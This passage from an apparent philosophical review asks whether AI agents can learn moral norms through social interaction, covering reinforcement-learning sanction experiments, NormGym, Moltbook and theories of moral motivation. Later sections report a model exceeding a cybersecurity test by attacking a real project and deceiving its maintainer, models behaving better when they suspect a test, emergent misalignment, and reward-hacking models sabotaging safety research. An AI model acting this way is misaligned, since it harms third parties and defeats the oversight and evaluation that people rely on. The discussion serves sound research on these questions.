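The taboo on the poisonous berry helped because punishment follows much sooner than the poison's effects. Surprisingly, agents learned to punish and to comply faster and more reliably when the pointless taboo was added to the useful one, and they did better in the middle stages of learning. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), the later version of this work, draws the same conclusion. Punishing takes skill, since an agent has to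 spot an offender, approach it and aim. A second taboo provides more offenders to practise on, and agents learn to avoid forbidden berries only once others punish reliably.

These agents learned very little about norms as such. The taboos were built into the game, which also marked offenders. To comply, an agent only had to avoid berries that tended to get it hit. The agents also could not tell the useful taboo from the pointless one unless they worked out the effects of the poison for themselves. Preschoolers can usually make a similar distinction, between hitting and wearing pyjamas to school, because hitting makes somebody cry. In the berry game, the poison harms only the eater, and only much later.

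### Learning what the group will punish

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, used no ready-made taboos. In one of their games, agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so everyone gains if the group settles on one colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each does best if the others do the planting. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and turns grey once it has eaten.

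Agents can zap one another, and they learn whom to zap as follows.

1. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the program records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Holding fire counts as approval.
2. Every agent receives all of these records, including those of encounters it did not witness.
3. Each agent uses the records to train its own classifier, a network that looks at a situation and estimates the probability that the group would disapprove.
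4. When an agent zaps another, it receives a bonus if its classifier put that probability at 0.5 or more, and a penalty if the classifier put it lower.
5. The agent adjusts its behaviour by reinforcement learning to maximise its points from the game plus these bonuses and penalties.
6. After 50 million steps the researchers stop training the classifiers, while the agents go on learning how to act.

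In step 3, training reduces the classifier's average error over M recorded encounters:

error = −(1/M) Σ [z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c))]

Here, c is what the first agent saw, z is 1 if it fired and 0 if it did not, and Ψ(c) is the classifier's estimate. The error is largest when the classifier is confident and wrong.

The bonus in step 4 rewards agents for punishing as the group would, not for obeying. They learn to obey to avoid being zapped. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards removes it from the game for 25 steps and deducts 10 points.

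Over 20 runs, groups with classifiers were better at settling on one colour, and they collected more reward even after losses from punishment. They did not zap more often than groups without classifiers, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped and when. Some groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If many agents happen to plant blue early and zap those who don't, the classifiers learn this pattern and the bonuses strengthen it.

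Vinitsky and colleagues also tested how much the public records mattered in a second game, about cleaning up pollution. Agents whose classifiers learned only from sanctions they had witnessed did better than agents with no classifier but worse than agents with the full records. The agents with the full records therefore benefited from information about encounters they had not taken part in, much as people learn from gossip.

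Sanctions may not be necessary for learning what a norm requires. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan describe agents that infer norms by watching experienced agents in a society without punishment. Newcomers learned the norms quickly, and groups that started without norms converged on shared ones. But these agents comply with whatever norms they infer, so the experiments do not explain why an agent would want to comply.

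In Vinitsky's society, a transgression is whatever the group has punished in similar situations. An agent therefore cannot conclude that the group is wrong about blue berries. McDowell saw this problem in letting a community's inclinations decide what is correct. The classifier also uses only a single image, so it cannot distinguish accidental planting of the wrong colour from deliberate planting.

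### Fifty rules for a café

A language model's training text already covers queues and the house rules a café may have. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore invented 50 arbitrary rules for *NormGym*, to test whether a model could learn a rule that text could not have taught it. Examples include leaving by the left door, moving only on even-numbered turns, queuing in a zigzag, and using the exit assigned to one's shirt colour.

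The model controls a newcomer in a simulated café with five to nine scripted agents. The newcomer has two errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Most of the other agents obey the hidden rule, but at least one ignores it. When anyone breaks the rule, a red X appears on them for one step. The newcomer loses 20 points each time it breaks the rule and gains 10 for each errand.

At every step the model outputs its current guess at the rule. After 200 steps the researchers freeze the latest guess and test the model in new episodes, half of them in the café and half in unfamiliar places such as a bank or a library. The shortest route always breaks the rule, and the model succeeds only if it finishes both errands without a violation.

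The table shows the percentage of successful episodes. Access rules restrict where agents may go, procedure rules restrict how or when they move, coordination rules set the shape of the queue, and allocation rules determine who gets which seat, door or space.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All rules, café | All rules, new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
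| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B (small) | 8.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Best reinforcement-learning program | 44.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| Best person on each of 25 rules | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol when told the rule | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |

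Three other small models, from the GLM, Qwen and Llama families, succeeded in fewer than 2% of episodes. The human figures show only that people can solve the tasks, because the table counts the best person on each rule. Fifty people tried two of the 25 rules each, or about four people per rule. The average person may have done no better than Claude Opus 5.

The reinforcement-learning programs trained for a million steps on each rule. In the café tests, they waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they did nothing but wait. A program can avoid punishment by waiting, even if it hasn't learned the rule.

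The last row matters most for the claim that moral concepts require participation. A machine's failure with local manners supports that claim only if the machine still fails once it knows the rule. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate more than doubled when it was told the rule, so it mostly lacked local information.

### Learning from other agents' mistakes

Binze Li and colleagues used another language model to score how well each stated belief matched the true rule. Beliefs improved most after the newcomer broke the rule itself, less after it saw another agent penalised, and hardly at all after it saw agents behaving acceptably. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. It saw others make 173 such moves without a penalty, but gave up the belief only when it was penalised itself. Since penalties in the café are immediate and public,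 one unpenalised move should have refuted the belief. Most human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others at least as much as on their own violations.

Being corrected taught the models more than watching did, which seems to support the participation reading, but the set-up may have exaggerated the difference. The prompt described the model's own penalties in words, while penalties for others appeared as marks in the picture. The model could also see only the last ten steps and up to five earlier ones that involved a penalty, so it probably no longer had access to most of those 173 moves. Researchers could check this by giving a second model a recording of everything the first one saw, including its penalties, so that both had the same evidence but only the first had acted.

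The models did more than copy what they saw. The researchers took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and made all the other agents share an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. It still succeeded every time on six of the eight. However, the stronger models tended to infer too many rules. In Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% of the rules had no basis in the true norm, and these were often about areas to keep out of. Three-year-olds also infer norms too readily, but other people's reactions can correct them. The models' beliefs improved quickly for about 50 steps and then improved little, although the models kept breaking rules and being penalised.

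Training helped only a little. A small Qwen model was trained on 33 of the rules and tested on the other 17. It had never succeeded before training. The best method taught it both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' moves, and raised its success rate to 13.7%. The model became much better at judging whether a move broke a rule, but it still barely revised its beliefs after watching other agents. A larger model might benefit more.

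### A social network without socialisation

NormGym lasts for only 200 steps. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, offers a longer and less controlled test. It had about 2.6 million registered agents within weeks of its launch in early 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examines whether taking part changed what these agents wrote.

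They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects have similar numbers. They then made three comparisons.

- They compared the first and second half of each agent's posts. Most agents changed little, the most active changed least, and agents were as likely to move away from the network's average as towards it.
- They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out those with the best and worst votes, and checked whether its next ten posts were more like the popular ones. They were not, and the results looked the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random.
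- They compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. Commenting did not make its later posts more like that one.

Ming Li and colleagues conclude that the agents interacted without influencing one another. But their measures detect changes in subject and phrasing better than changes in norms. For example, an agent could learn to admit mistakes while still writing about the same subjects in much the same words. They also compared the agents with random baselines rather than people, so it is unclear how much human users would change on the same measures in a few weeks.

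Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, studied how members respond when someone challenges what they have written, which is closer to a norm. They compared five Moltbook communities with similar ones on Reddit, such as a philosophy community on each site, using Reddit comments from before language models were common. After a challenge such as "source?" or "that's wrong", the original author returned to the discussion 40.9% of the time on Reddit and 1.2% of the time on Moltbook. The method for finding challenges made more mistakes on Moltbook, and correcting for this narrowed the gap but did not close it.

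The few Moltbook authors who did return often addressed the criticism properly. To find out why so few returned, Zhang and colleagues tested four models under different conditions. GPT-5.4 used the language of correction, such as "you're right" or "to clarify", in 40.9% of cases when it was shown the criticism, 7.8% when it was shown no comment, and 7.3% when it was shown a comment on the same topic that did not challenge it. Much of the problem on Moltbook may therefore be that criticism never reached the agents it was meant for.

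This makes Moltbook a weak test of whether participation can socialise an agent, since many of its agents may have posted without ever reading the replies. The platform does show that putting many agents together does not automatically lead them to interact socially.

### Agreeing on a name

When agents do receive feedback, they can develop shared conventions that nobody gave them. Ashery and colleagues showed this in a 2025 study, first released as *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). They paired up language-model agents at random from a group of 24, and each agent chose a name from a list of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five rounds and was not told that it belonged to a larger group. The groups still reliably settled on a single name.

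Whether the agreement counts as a norm depends on what else could have produced it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes three tests that work for any kind of agent.

1. Does behaviour in the group become more uniform?
2. Do the agents keep it uniform by affecting things that matter to one another? If so, it should disappear when they can no longer do this, unless they have already internalised it.
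3. Do similar groups settle on different behaviours?

The second test excludes cases such as animals that all drink at the only water source. The third excludes races, such as trading firms competing to react fastest to price changes, because competition pushes every firm towards the same limit and leaves the group nothing to choose. Vinitsky's berry colours seem to pass all three tests, since zapping kept each group to a colour and different groups settled on different colours.

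The naming game passes the third test only weakly, because groups are strongly biased towards particular names even when individual agents are not. When Ashery and colleagues offered only two names, all 40 groups chose M over Q, and all 40 chose Alice over Bob. Only the choice between F and J was fairly open, with F winning 24 times out of 40. Anagnou and Salge describe a 2026 follow-up by Flint and colleagues, who simulated much larger groups. Above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about ten thousand depending on the model and the words, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. Interaction could amplify or reverse a preference that individual agents already had, or create one where they had none. In each case, agreement in groups above that size fails the third test, because the groups no longer differed from one another.

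The agents in the naming game did not need to discover why agreement mattered, because their instructions specified the reward for each match. They also had no reason to think that an agent that chose a different name had done anything wrong. A convention, such as a language, can exist without people understanding why agreement matters or believing that deviation is wrong.

### Norms as patterns to complete

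In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo, who worked on both berry experiments, and his colleagues offer a general account of how people and machines follow norms. They argue that people usually decide how to behave by asking what a person like them does in a situation like this, and seldom by calculating which action has the best results. They see this as completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. A guest at a funeral lowers their voice because the setting, their role and their memories of other funerals make that the natural continuation.

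Sanctions shape the patterns. If a guest laughs loudly at a funeral and the others glare, everyone present will draw on that episode at the next one. A norm exists where people have come to usually respond to some behaviour with approval or disapproval. Newcomers can follow explicit norms, such as "no phones during the service", as soon as someone mentions them, but they have to pick up implicit ones from many examples.

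This theory helps explain why language models predict everyday norms so well, since text describes huge numbers of situations and people's reactions to them. It also implies that participation is useful mainly as a source of examples, so a learner who read about the glare could, in principle, complete the pattern as well as one who received it.

The theory explains moral criticism less well. The first people in a society to condemn slavery did something that few people like them did. A defender of the theory could say that these critics extended a pattern from elsewhere, such as a religious teaching that all people are equal. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any behaviour continues some pattern. The theory also uses the same mechanism to explain rules about funeral clothes and rules against cruelty, so it doesn't by itself explain why young children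 think hitting would be wrong even if nobody disapproved. The obvious candidate for the additional explanation is the effect of hitting on the victim.

### A new concept or a local rule?

None of these experiments shows an agent acquiring a moral concept that it lacked. NormGym's rules concern doors, seats and queues, and a model can state each rule in words it already understands. The reinforcement-learning agents are better candidates because they started with much less. Through interaction, Vinitsky's agents learned to tell conduct that their group punishes from conduct that it tolerates. But their designers had already given each agent a classifier with those two categories and a motive to punish accordingly. Interaction only determined what conduct went into each category, which is roughly the role that nativists give it in children.

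"Punished around here" is also very different from "wrong". Vinitsky's agents have no excuses or apologies, and a victim cannot let an offender off. They also zap one another to get at berries, and the penalty for the target is the same whether it is zapped by a rival or for a transgression. In Darwall's terms, these agents put pressure on one another without making claims. An agent could learn to avoid being zapped the same way it would learn to avoid falling rocks.

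### Socialising a model whose weights are fixed

Children change as they are socialised, but a language model's weights, the values it learned in training, usually stay the same while people use it. The model can still learn as part of an agent, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes as a model and a harness, the code that writes the model's prompts, stores its memories and connects it to tools. More and more of an agent's learning happens while it is in use, through what the harness gives the model. In NormGym, a model had to fit everything it learned about the café into its written belief before the final tests.

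Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2025) which suggests that such learning can accumulate. Groups of twelve agents, all running the same model, decided how much to give one another over twelve rounds. Each agent wrote its strategy as a single sentence. After each game the more successful half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice and scores. Over ten generations, groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative and groups running GPT-4o became less cooperative. No weights changed, so later agents inherited only text. Since the two models changed in opposite directions under the same process, their training evidently affected how they used the advice.

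Socialisation of this kind is easy to undo or copy. Deleting the notes turns the agent back into a newcomer, and copying them to another agent running the same model socialises that agent in the same way almost instantly. Notes also bring back the difficulty of writing values down as a list, though the machine now writes it. If shapelessness is true, no list of plain descriptions could capture tact. But a model may need much less than a complete description, because it reads its notes with concepts it has already learned. A reader who understands visits, privacy and embarrassment can infer a good deal from a note as short as "She hates it when people drop in unannounced".

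Developers can also change a model's weights, either by training it on people's reactions or by having it practise in simulated societies. Anagnou and Salge accept that human-feedback training is a form of social maintenance, since people reward the answers they prefer. But the rewards stop once developers release the model, which keeps only the habit it learned. They also warn that an agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to do better, then behave no differently. Researchers therefore have to check an agent's later behaviour to know whether it has been socialised.

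## Does a learner that grasps moral concepts come to care about them?

An agent that apologises for breaking a norm and then breaks it again may still understand the norm. The argument for socialising machines requires more than understanding, since step 6 is the claim that socialisation also gives a learner a sense of how much moral concepts matter. This would be easy to achieve if anyone who grasped a moral concept had to care about what it refers to. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anything like this is true even of people.

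### Judging an act wrong and being moved by it

If a man says over lunch that eating meat is wrong, then orders a steak without any reluctance, his friends will wonder whether he meant it. Motivational internalists think the friends are right to wonder, because a sincere moral judgement always carries some motive to act on it, though hunger or habit may outweigh that motive. Externalists think the judgement and the motive are separate, and that most people have both only because they also want to do what is right.

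The dispute has lasted because three claims all seem plausible but cannot all be true:

1. A moral judgement is a belief.
2. A moral judgement motivates by itself.
3. A belief never motivates without a separate desire.

Non-cognitivists such as Hare deny that moral judgments express beliefs. Externalists deny that moral judgments necessarily motivate the people who make them. McDowell rejects the claim that motivation always requires a desire in addition to a belief, since he thinks a kind person's view of a situation can move them without any further desire.

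In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith defends a qualified internalism, on which people who judge an act right are motivated to do it unless they are being irrational, for instance through weakness of will. He points out that when a good person changes their mind about which party they ought to vote for, their motivation changes too. An externalist has to explain this change by a general desire to do whatever is right. Smith finds this explanation unattractive because good people care directly about their friends or about fairness. Externalists can reply that a person may have both kinds of concern, and that the general one is useful when affection is lacking.

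Adina Roskies argued against internalism in 2003 with evidence from brain injuries. Some adults with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, still reason well about moral problems but behave irresponsibly and show weak bodily responses to disturbing pictures. Roskies thinks these patients make sincere moral judgements that don't move them. Her critics reply that a weak bodily response doesn't prove that a motive is missing, and that the patients may reason well about imaginary cases but badly about their own. Still, the patients learned their moral concepts in the ordinary way before the injury, so it is hard to claim that they never had those concepts.

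If internalism is true, a machine that is never motivated by its own moral verdicts is only predicting what people would call wrong, not making moral judgements. But it could predict this very accurately and behave just as badly. Internalism would change how we describe such a machine, but it would not help designers build a better one. For that, they need to know where the motive to act on moral judgements comes from.

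### The lever and the machinery

Some people who want to raise a machine like a child hope that its upbringing will make it care about morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues against this hope in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title refers to a science-fiction story in which a captain pries off the lever that lets an alien ship pass through asteroids and takes it back to his own ship, where it works just as well. It shouldn't work there, because he left behind the machinery it controlled. Yudkowsky thinks good parenting is like this lever, in that it works only when connected to the right machinery.

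1. Responding to one's surroundings takes machinery. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything required to grow the fur, plus something that detects the cold.
2. So becoming kind in response to kind parents takes more machinery than being kind whatever one's parents do.
3. Children have this machinery because natural selection built it over millions of years.
4. People overlook it because nearly every child has it, whereas upbringings visibly differ.
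5. A machine will have it only if its designers put it there.
6. So kind parents will not make just any machine kind.

Yudkowsky supports the third step with cases in which children do not simply absorb what surrounds them. Children who grow up hearing a jumble of languages without a consistent grammar develop a language that has one. He also argues that Soviet schools and posters failed to produce selfless workers because no known childhood makes human beings selfless. A machine designed to maximise paperclips would lack the machinery that shapes how children respond to their upbringing, so it would still want paperclips after a childhood with loving parents.

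The fifth step now looks weaker than the others. Yudkowsky pictured programmers writing out every response line by line, and argued that anyone who couldn't program plain niceness certainly couldn't program niceness that depends on upbringing. But language models picked up many humanlike responses from text, including resentful ones, without anyone writing out how they should respond to an insult or a kind word. So a machine can acquire complicated machinery by learning. This doesn't show that it also acquires the motive that goes with that machinery, because a model that learns to predict what kind people say also learns to predict what cruel people say.

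### A drive for approval

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has tried to work out what in the human brain makes people care about others. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into two parts. One learns during a person's life, and genes specify how the other works. The second part contains innate drives, which make pain bad and eating when hungry good. These drives play the same role as the reward function in reinforcement learning. *Social drives 1* (2025) distinguishes four social rewards. One of them, Sympathy Reward, makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant.

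Byrnes also describes what he calls Approval Reward, which is central to his explanation of why people follow norms. According to *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), it is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other and one can see that the other is pleased or displeased. It then spreads to situations where nobody else is present. Someone who finds a wallet on an empty street may feel uneasy about keeping it just from imagining what a friend would think.

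Byrnes thinks some rewards for good behaviour would not have this effect. Suppose engineers secretly press a reward button whenever they notice a robot following the rules. He predicts that the robot would come to want to be *noticed* following the rules and would have no objection to deceiving people, because its reward depends on what the engineers see. A person's Approval Reward depends partly on the person's own thoughts, so even planning to keep the wallet feels bad. Byrnes thinks this is also why people have wishes about their own desires, such as wishing they liked homework or didn't want sweets. For an ordinary reinforcement learner, wanting something is good only because it helps the learner get it.

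Byrnes concludes that agents built mainly by reinforcement learning will lack Approval Reward unless their programmers deliberately include it, which he says nobody yet knows how to do. Language models, by contrast, partly behave as if they had this drive because they imitate people. Pessimists think the resemblance is fake or fragile and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes does not take a side because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI.

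The brain circuit Byrnes proposes is still a hypothesis, and no one has yet found the groups of cells it would involve. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also argues that evolution probably gave the brain many specific training signals, but it draws on Byrnes, so it is not independent support. Approval Reward would explain conformity better than goodness. A boy whose friends admire cruelty would take pride in being cruel, and only sympathy or different friends would hold him back.

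### Learning to take other people into account

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks general learning can play a much larger role. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he asks how a machine could learn to detect the ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. He starts from infants, who depend completely on other people and so have to predict them. To predict people well, a child must represent what they want and believe from those people's own positions. Railton compares this to the way a foraging animal maps the ground independently of where it is standing. The child can use the same map of the social world to learn what harms others, who is trustworthy, and whether someone acted on purpose.

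Children also learn faster if they begin by trusting and cooperating, because a child who relied on no one without proof that they were reliable would never get that proof. So Railton sees ethical sensitivity as part of general intelligence, rather than a component that designers could add or remove. He notes that toddlers help strangers without reward, and that children of three or four resist an authority's rule if they think it harmful or unfair. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), he adds that children's moral development keeps pace with their understanding of causes and of other minds.

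Railton's evidence about adults comes from polls of his own students, which he regards as only suggestive. He gave them two new trolley cases. In one, the only way to save five workers is to beckon to a man, who will step onto the track and be killed. In the other, waving the five workers off the track will also draw one bystander onto it. Between 60% and 70% said one should not beckon, but 70% to 90% said one should wave. Most said they would trust a roommate less for having beckoned, while for most, waving made no difference. They also expected to feel shame in front of the dead man's family if they had beckoned, and guilt if they had waved. Railton thinks people reach such verdicts by simulating the act, including what sort of person would do it and whether they could face others afterwards.

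An accurate model of someone's feelings is as useful to a swindler as to a friend. Railton says that a machine wouldn't need to feel what others feel, as long as it could model their states and "accord intrinsic weight" to their goals. But an externalist thinks that weight could be missing, and better modelling doesn't supply it. The students' simulations may affect what they do because imagined shame hurts, and Byrnes would attribute that hurt to Approval Reward.

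Railton's other answer is that cooperation is in the learner's own interest. Exploiters can live off a trusting community but cannot build one, and he expects even superintelligent machines to see that people are more useful as partners than as servants. David Hume described the weakness of this kind of argument in 1751 with his "sensible knave", who is honest except when cheating is safe and profitable. A machine that cooperated for Railton's reason might stop once it no longer needed people. However, Railton also suggests giving machines a tendency to trust and cooperate from the start. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree that something must be built into the learner, and disagree mainly about how much.

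Janhonen would also build something in from the start. Since a machine has no moral emotions of its own, its goals would be sensitive to the emotions that people express. Anger or disgust at something the machine did would count against doing it again, and over time the machine would learn to avoid whatever it expected people to disapprove of. Janhonen hopes this would amount to an artificial conscience. Janhonen also distinguishes people who merely comply with a norm from those who have internalised it.

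By Byrnes's reasoning, Janhonen's machine is dangerously similar to the robot with the reward button. Suppose it breaks a vase while the family is out. If it has learned to minimise the disapproval it expects, hiding the pieces may work better than confessing. For the machine to be honest, the thought of hiding them would have to count against the plan even if no one would find out. Janhonen could add a signal that does this, but making the machine better at reading faces would not produce one. Systems that learn from approval can also game it in other ways.

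### A model that said the act would be harmful

A recent incident shows how far a current model's behaviour can diverge from its stated judgements. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing what AI models could do in cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it deliberately made the conditions for such tests permissive, allowing internet access and switching off some safety filters. Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to attack a real software project and deceived its maintainer. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

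Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated. If it sincerely believed this, it was mistaken about the facts, and its values may have been fine. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by recreating the situation in a simulation, and found that the model's reasons for thinking the people were not real were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most extreme.

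Internalists can accept this, because they claim only that a sincere judgement carries *some* motive, and the motive to finish the task might have been stronger. But even a weak motive should make some difference across many runs. The attacks did not become less frequent when the model learned that the target was real, which is therefore a bigger problem for internalists than the original attack. They might reply that the model's answers were never sincere judgements.

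Another possible explanation is that the model didn't think about harm while it was working. It gave its verdict in answer to a direct question, and a person who would condemn speeding may not think about it when late for a train. That would be a failure to notice what matters, which Kilov and colleagues treat as a separate part of moral competence. Researchers could test this by having the model judge each action just before taking it. If it still attacked, inattention would be a much less likely explanation.

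Anthropic called the model's conduct a severe form of dishonesty. In an earlier assessment of other incidents, it had found that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to recklessness and biased reasoning. It could not identify a single cause in training, but found that biased reasoning had become less common across its models over time. A model that reasons its way to a convenient conclusion, such as that nobody real is involved, resembles a person making excuses. In people, excuses can be a sign of conscience, since someone with no scruples wouldn't need them. It would be rash to assume the same of a model, which may have learned to make excuses from human text without having any scruples to overcome.

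Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also described the situation as a test more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A model that behaves well because it thinks someone is watching would be like Byrnes's robot, which wants people to notice it following the rules.

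### When narrow misconduct spreads

Other experiments suggest that a model's moral concepts do affect its conduct, although not always for the better. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model a selected set of questions on unrelated subjects, and about 20% of its answers were clearly malicious, such as the claim that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no malicious answers to these questions. The trained model gave them less often on a broader set of questions.

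The researchers trained another model on the same kind of flawed code, but in these examples the user had asked for the flaws to teach a security class. This model did not become malicious. The code was equally bad in both cases, so the difference must have come from whether the assistant was betraying the user or helping them by supplying it. The model evidently represented that distinction, and it affected how far the bad conduct spread.

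In another 2025 study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated, but they misbehaved much less in other ways. Again, the effect depended on whether the model had reason to see the act as wrong.

One explanation is that the model has learned from text about many sorts of characters, and treats each training example as evidence about which one it should be. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this in 2025. Training a model on a narrow kind of misconduct strengthened a pattern in its internal states that was also active when it processed quotations from morally dubious characters. When the researchers strengthened this pattern directly, a well-behaved model became malicious, and when they weakened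 it, a malicious model behaved better.

For Railton these results are partly encouraging, because they show that ethical concepts can organise a model's behaviour across many subjects. If betraying users in one area makes a model worse in general, dealing honestly with them in one area might make it better in general. But the results also fit Yudkowsky's argument, since the same understanding supported good and bad conduct equally well, and a small amount of training determined which the model showed. Wang and colleagues then largely restored good behaviour with a few hundred ordinary examples. That many examples of ordinary decency would rarely reform a person, so whatever these models cared about was easier to change than a person's values usually are.

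### What would count as caring

Suppose a machine that schedules deliveries could meet its target by lying to a customer who would never find out, but it tells the truth. The writers discussed here would each need to know something different before agreeing that it cares about honesty.

Janhonen would probably be satisfied if the machine had learned from people's reactions that lying was unacceptable, and if this now guided it when nobody was there to react. Railton would ask whether the customer's interests had counted in the decision for their own sake, and he would want the machine to be able to refuse an order it judged harmful. Neither of them requires the machine to feel anything. Railton points out that governments and universities keep commitments without having feelings.

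Byrnes's account sets a more demanding standard, because the machine would have to dislike the idea of lying, as someone who takes pride in being honest does. Yudkowsky's essay implies that the machine's goal is what matters. A paperclip maximiser might tell the truth for years because honest firms get more orders, so the test would be whether it stayed honest once lying did it no harm.

An internalist like Smith would look for a motive that changes with the machine's judgement. If the machine learned that the customer was waiting for medicine, and so judged the lie worse, the machine should become less willing to tell it. The standard is modest, since it allows the machine to give in to temptation sometimes. Mythos 5 did not meet this standard in AISI's recreations of the incident.

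## How could a system be designed to acquire values from people?

Designers of systems that will deal with people have to decide which values to specify and which to let the system learn. Several roboticists have proposed machines that learn norms mainly from people's reactions. Companies that make language models rely more on text. They write down the values they want and train models on documents and examples that explain those values.

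### Arvan's trilemma

A designer who tells a machine not to harm people must also settle what "harm" means. Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that there are three ways to do this and that all of them go wrong.

1. Designers can fix the meaning of every moral term. The machine then applies its definitions mechanically, even where most people would make an exception. In the film *I, Robot*, a robot at a car crash saves a man instead of a child because his chance of survival is slightly higher.
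2. Designers can let the machine interpret the terms. Experts disagree about them, so it will find many interpretations to choose from. For example, Kant's principle that one must never treat people merely as a means might require their actual consent, their possible consent, or the consent they would give if they were rational and impartial. The film's central computer decides that protecting humanity from harm means enslaving it.
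3. The machine can learn what the terms mean from how people behave. It will then probably copy human faults such as theft and violence, and may be better at them than people are.

Arvan thinks people escape this trilemma by imagining different pasts and futures, and by negotiating with one another over what their principles require. Machines could do the same, perhaps more reliably because of their greater processing power. Participation is important to this proposal because a machine needs somebody to negotiate with.

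The third problem is less severe for a learner that observes more than what people do. A model that reads court reports learns that people steal, but also that others condemn them for it. Reading the reports does not guarantee that the model will act on the condemnation rather than copy the theft. Designers can also combine the three options, as most recent proposals do.

### Janhonen's socialised agent

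Janhonen's design is for machines that work somewhat independently among people, such as service or security robots. The machine first learns to detect approval and disapproval from tone of voice, posture and facial expression as well as words. Janhonen puts this ahead of recognising emotions in general or working out what people believe, because infants respond to approving and forbidding voices long before they can do either. Anja Austermann and Seiji Yamada built a simple version, a robot that learned to recognise praise and criticism from its user's speech, tone and touch. But people show disapproval in different ways, so a robot may have to learn each person's habits. It must also recognise when a reaction isn't about its conduct, as when someone swears because they have missed a train.

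The next step is to connect these reactions to the machine's goals. Janhonen suggests a "social error function", which measures the difference between what the machine did and what people wanted. The machine is meant to reduce this difference. To predict how people will react, it needs a model of the local culture. Janhonen cites researchers who asked a group of Pakistanis about hypothetical actions by a peacekeeping robot and used the answers to estimate how each action would affect values that matter in that culture. Since no survey could cover every situation, Janhonen would have machines learn most of this from reactions they observe.

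A machine that tried to please only the person in front of it would be easy to misuse. Janhonen therefore wants it to predict how a wider, imagined audience would react, and to let that audience's disapproval outweigh pressure from one person. Janhonen's example is *Pushed to the Edge*, a television programme in which the mentalist Derren Brown pressured people to commit what they believed was murder. Janhonen is sure the pressure would have failed if the participants had known a large audience was watching. Janhonen also wants the machine to aim for actions that people would approve of if they knew about them, whether or not anyone will praise it.

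Over time, the machine would pass through stages adapted from Kohlberg's account of moral development. At first it would only adjust its behaviour to people's reactions. Later it would follow norms even when nobody reacts, because it has internalised what people expect. Finally, it might reason about the norms and reject some, although Janhonen doubts whether machines should ever become fully independent of human convention. Careful reasoning takes a lot of computation, so the machine would use it mainly when social signals conflict, and would at first refer such cases to a person.

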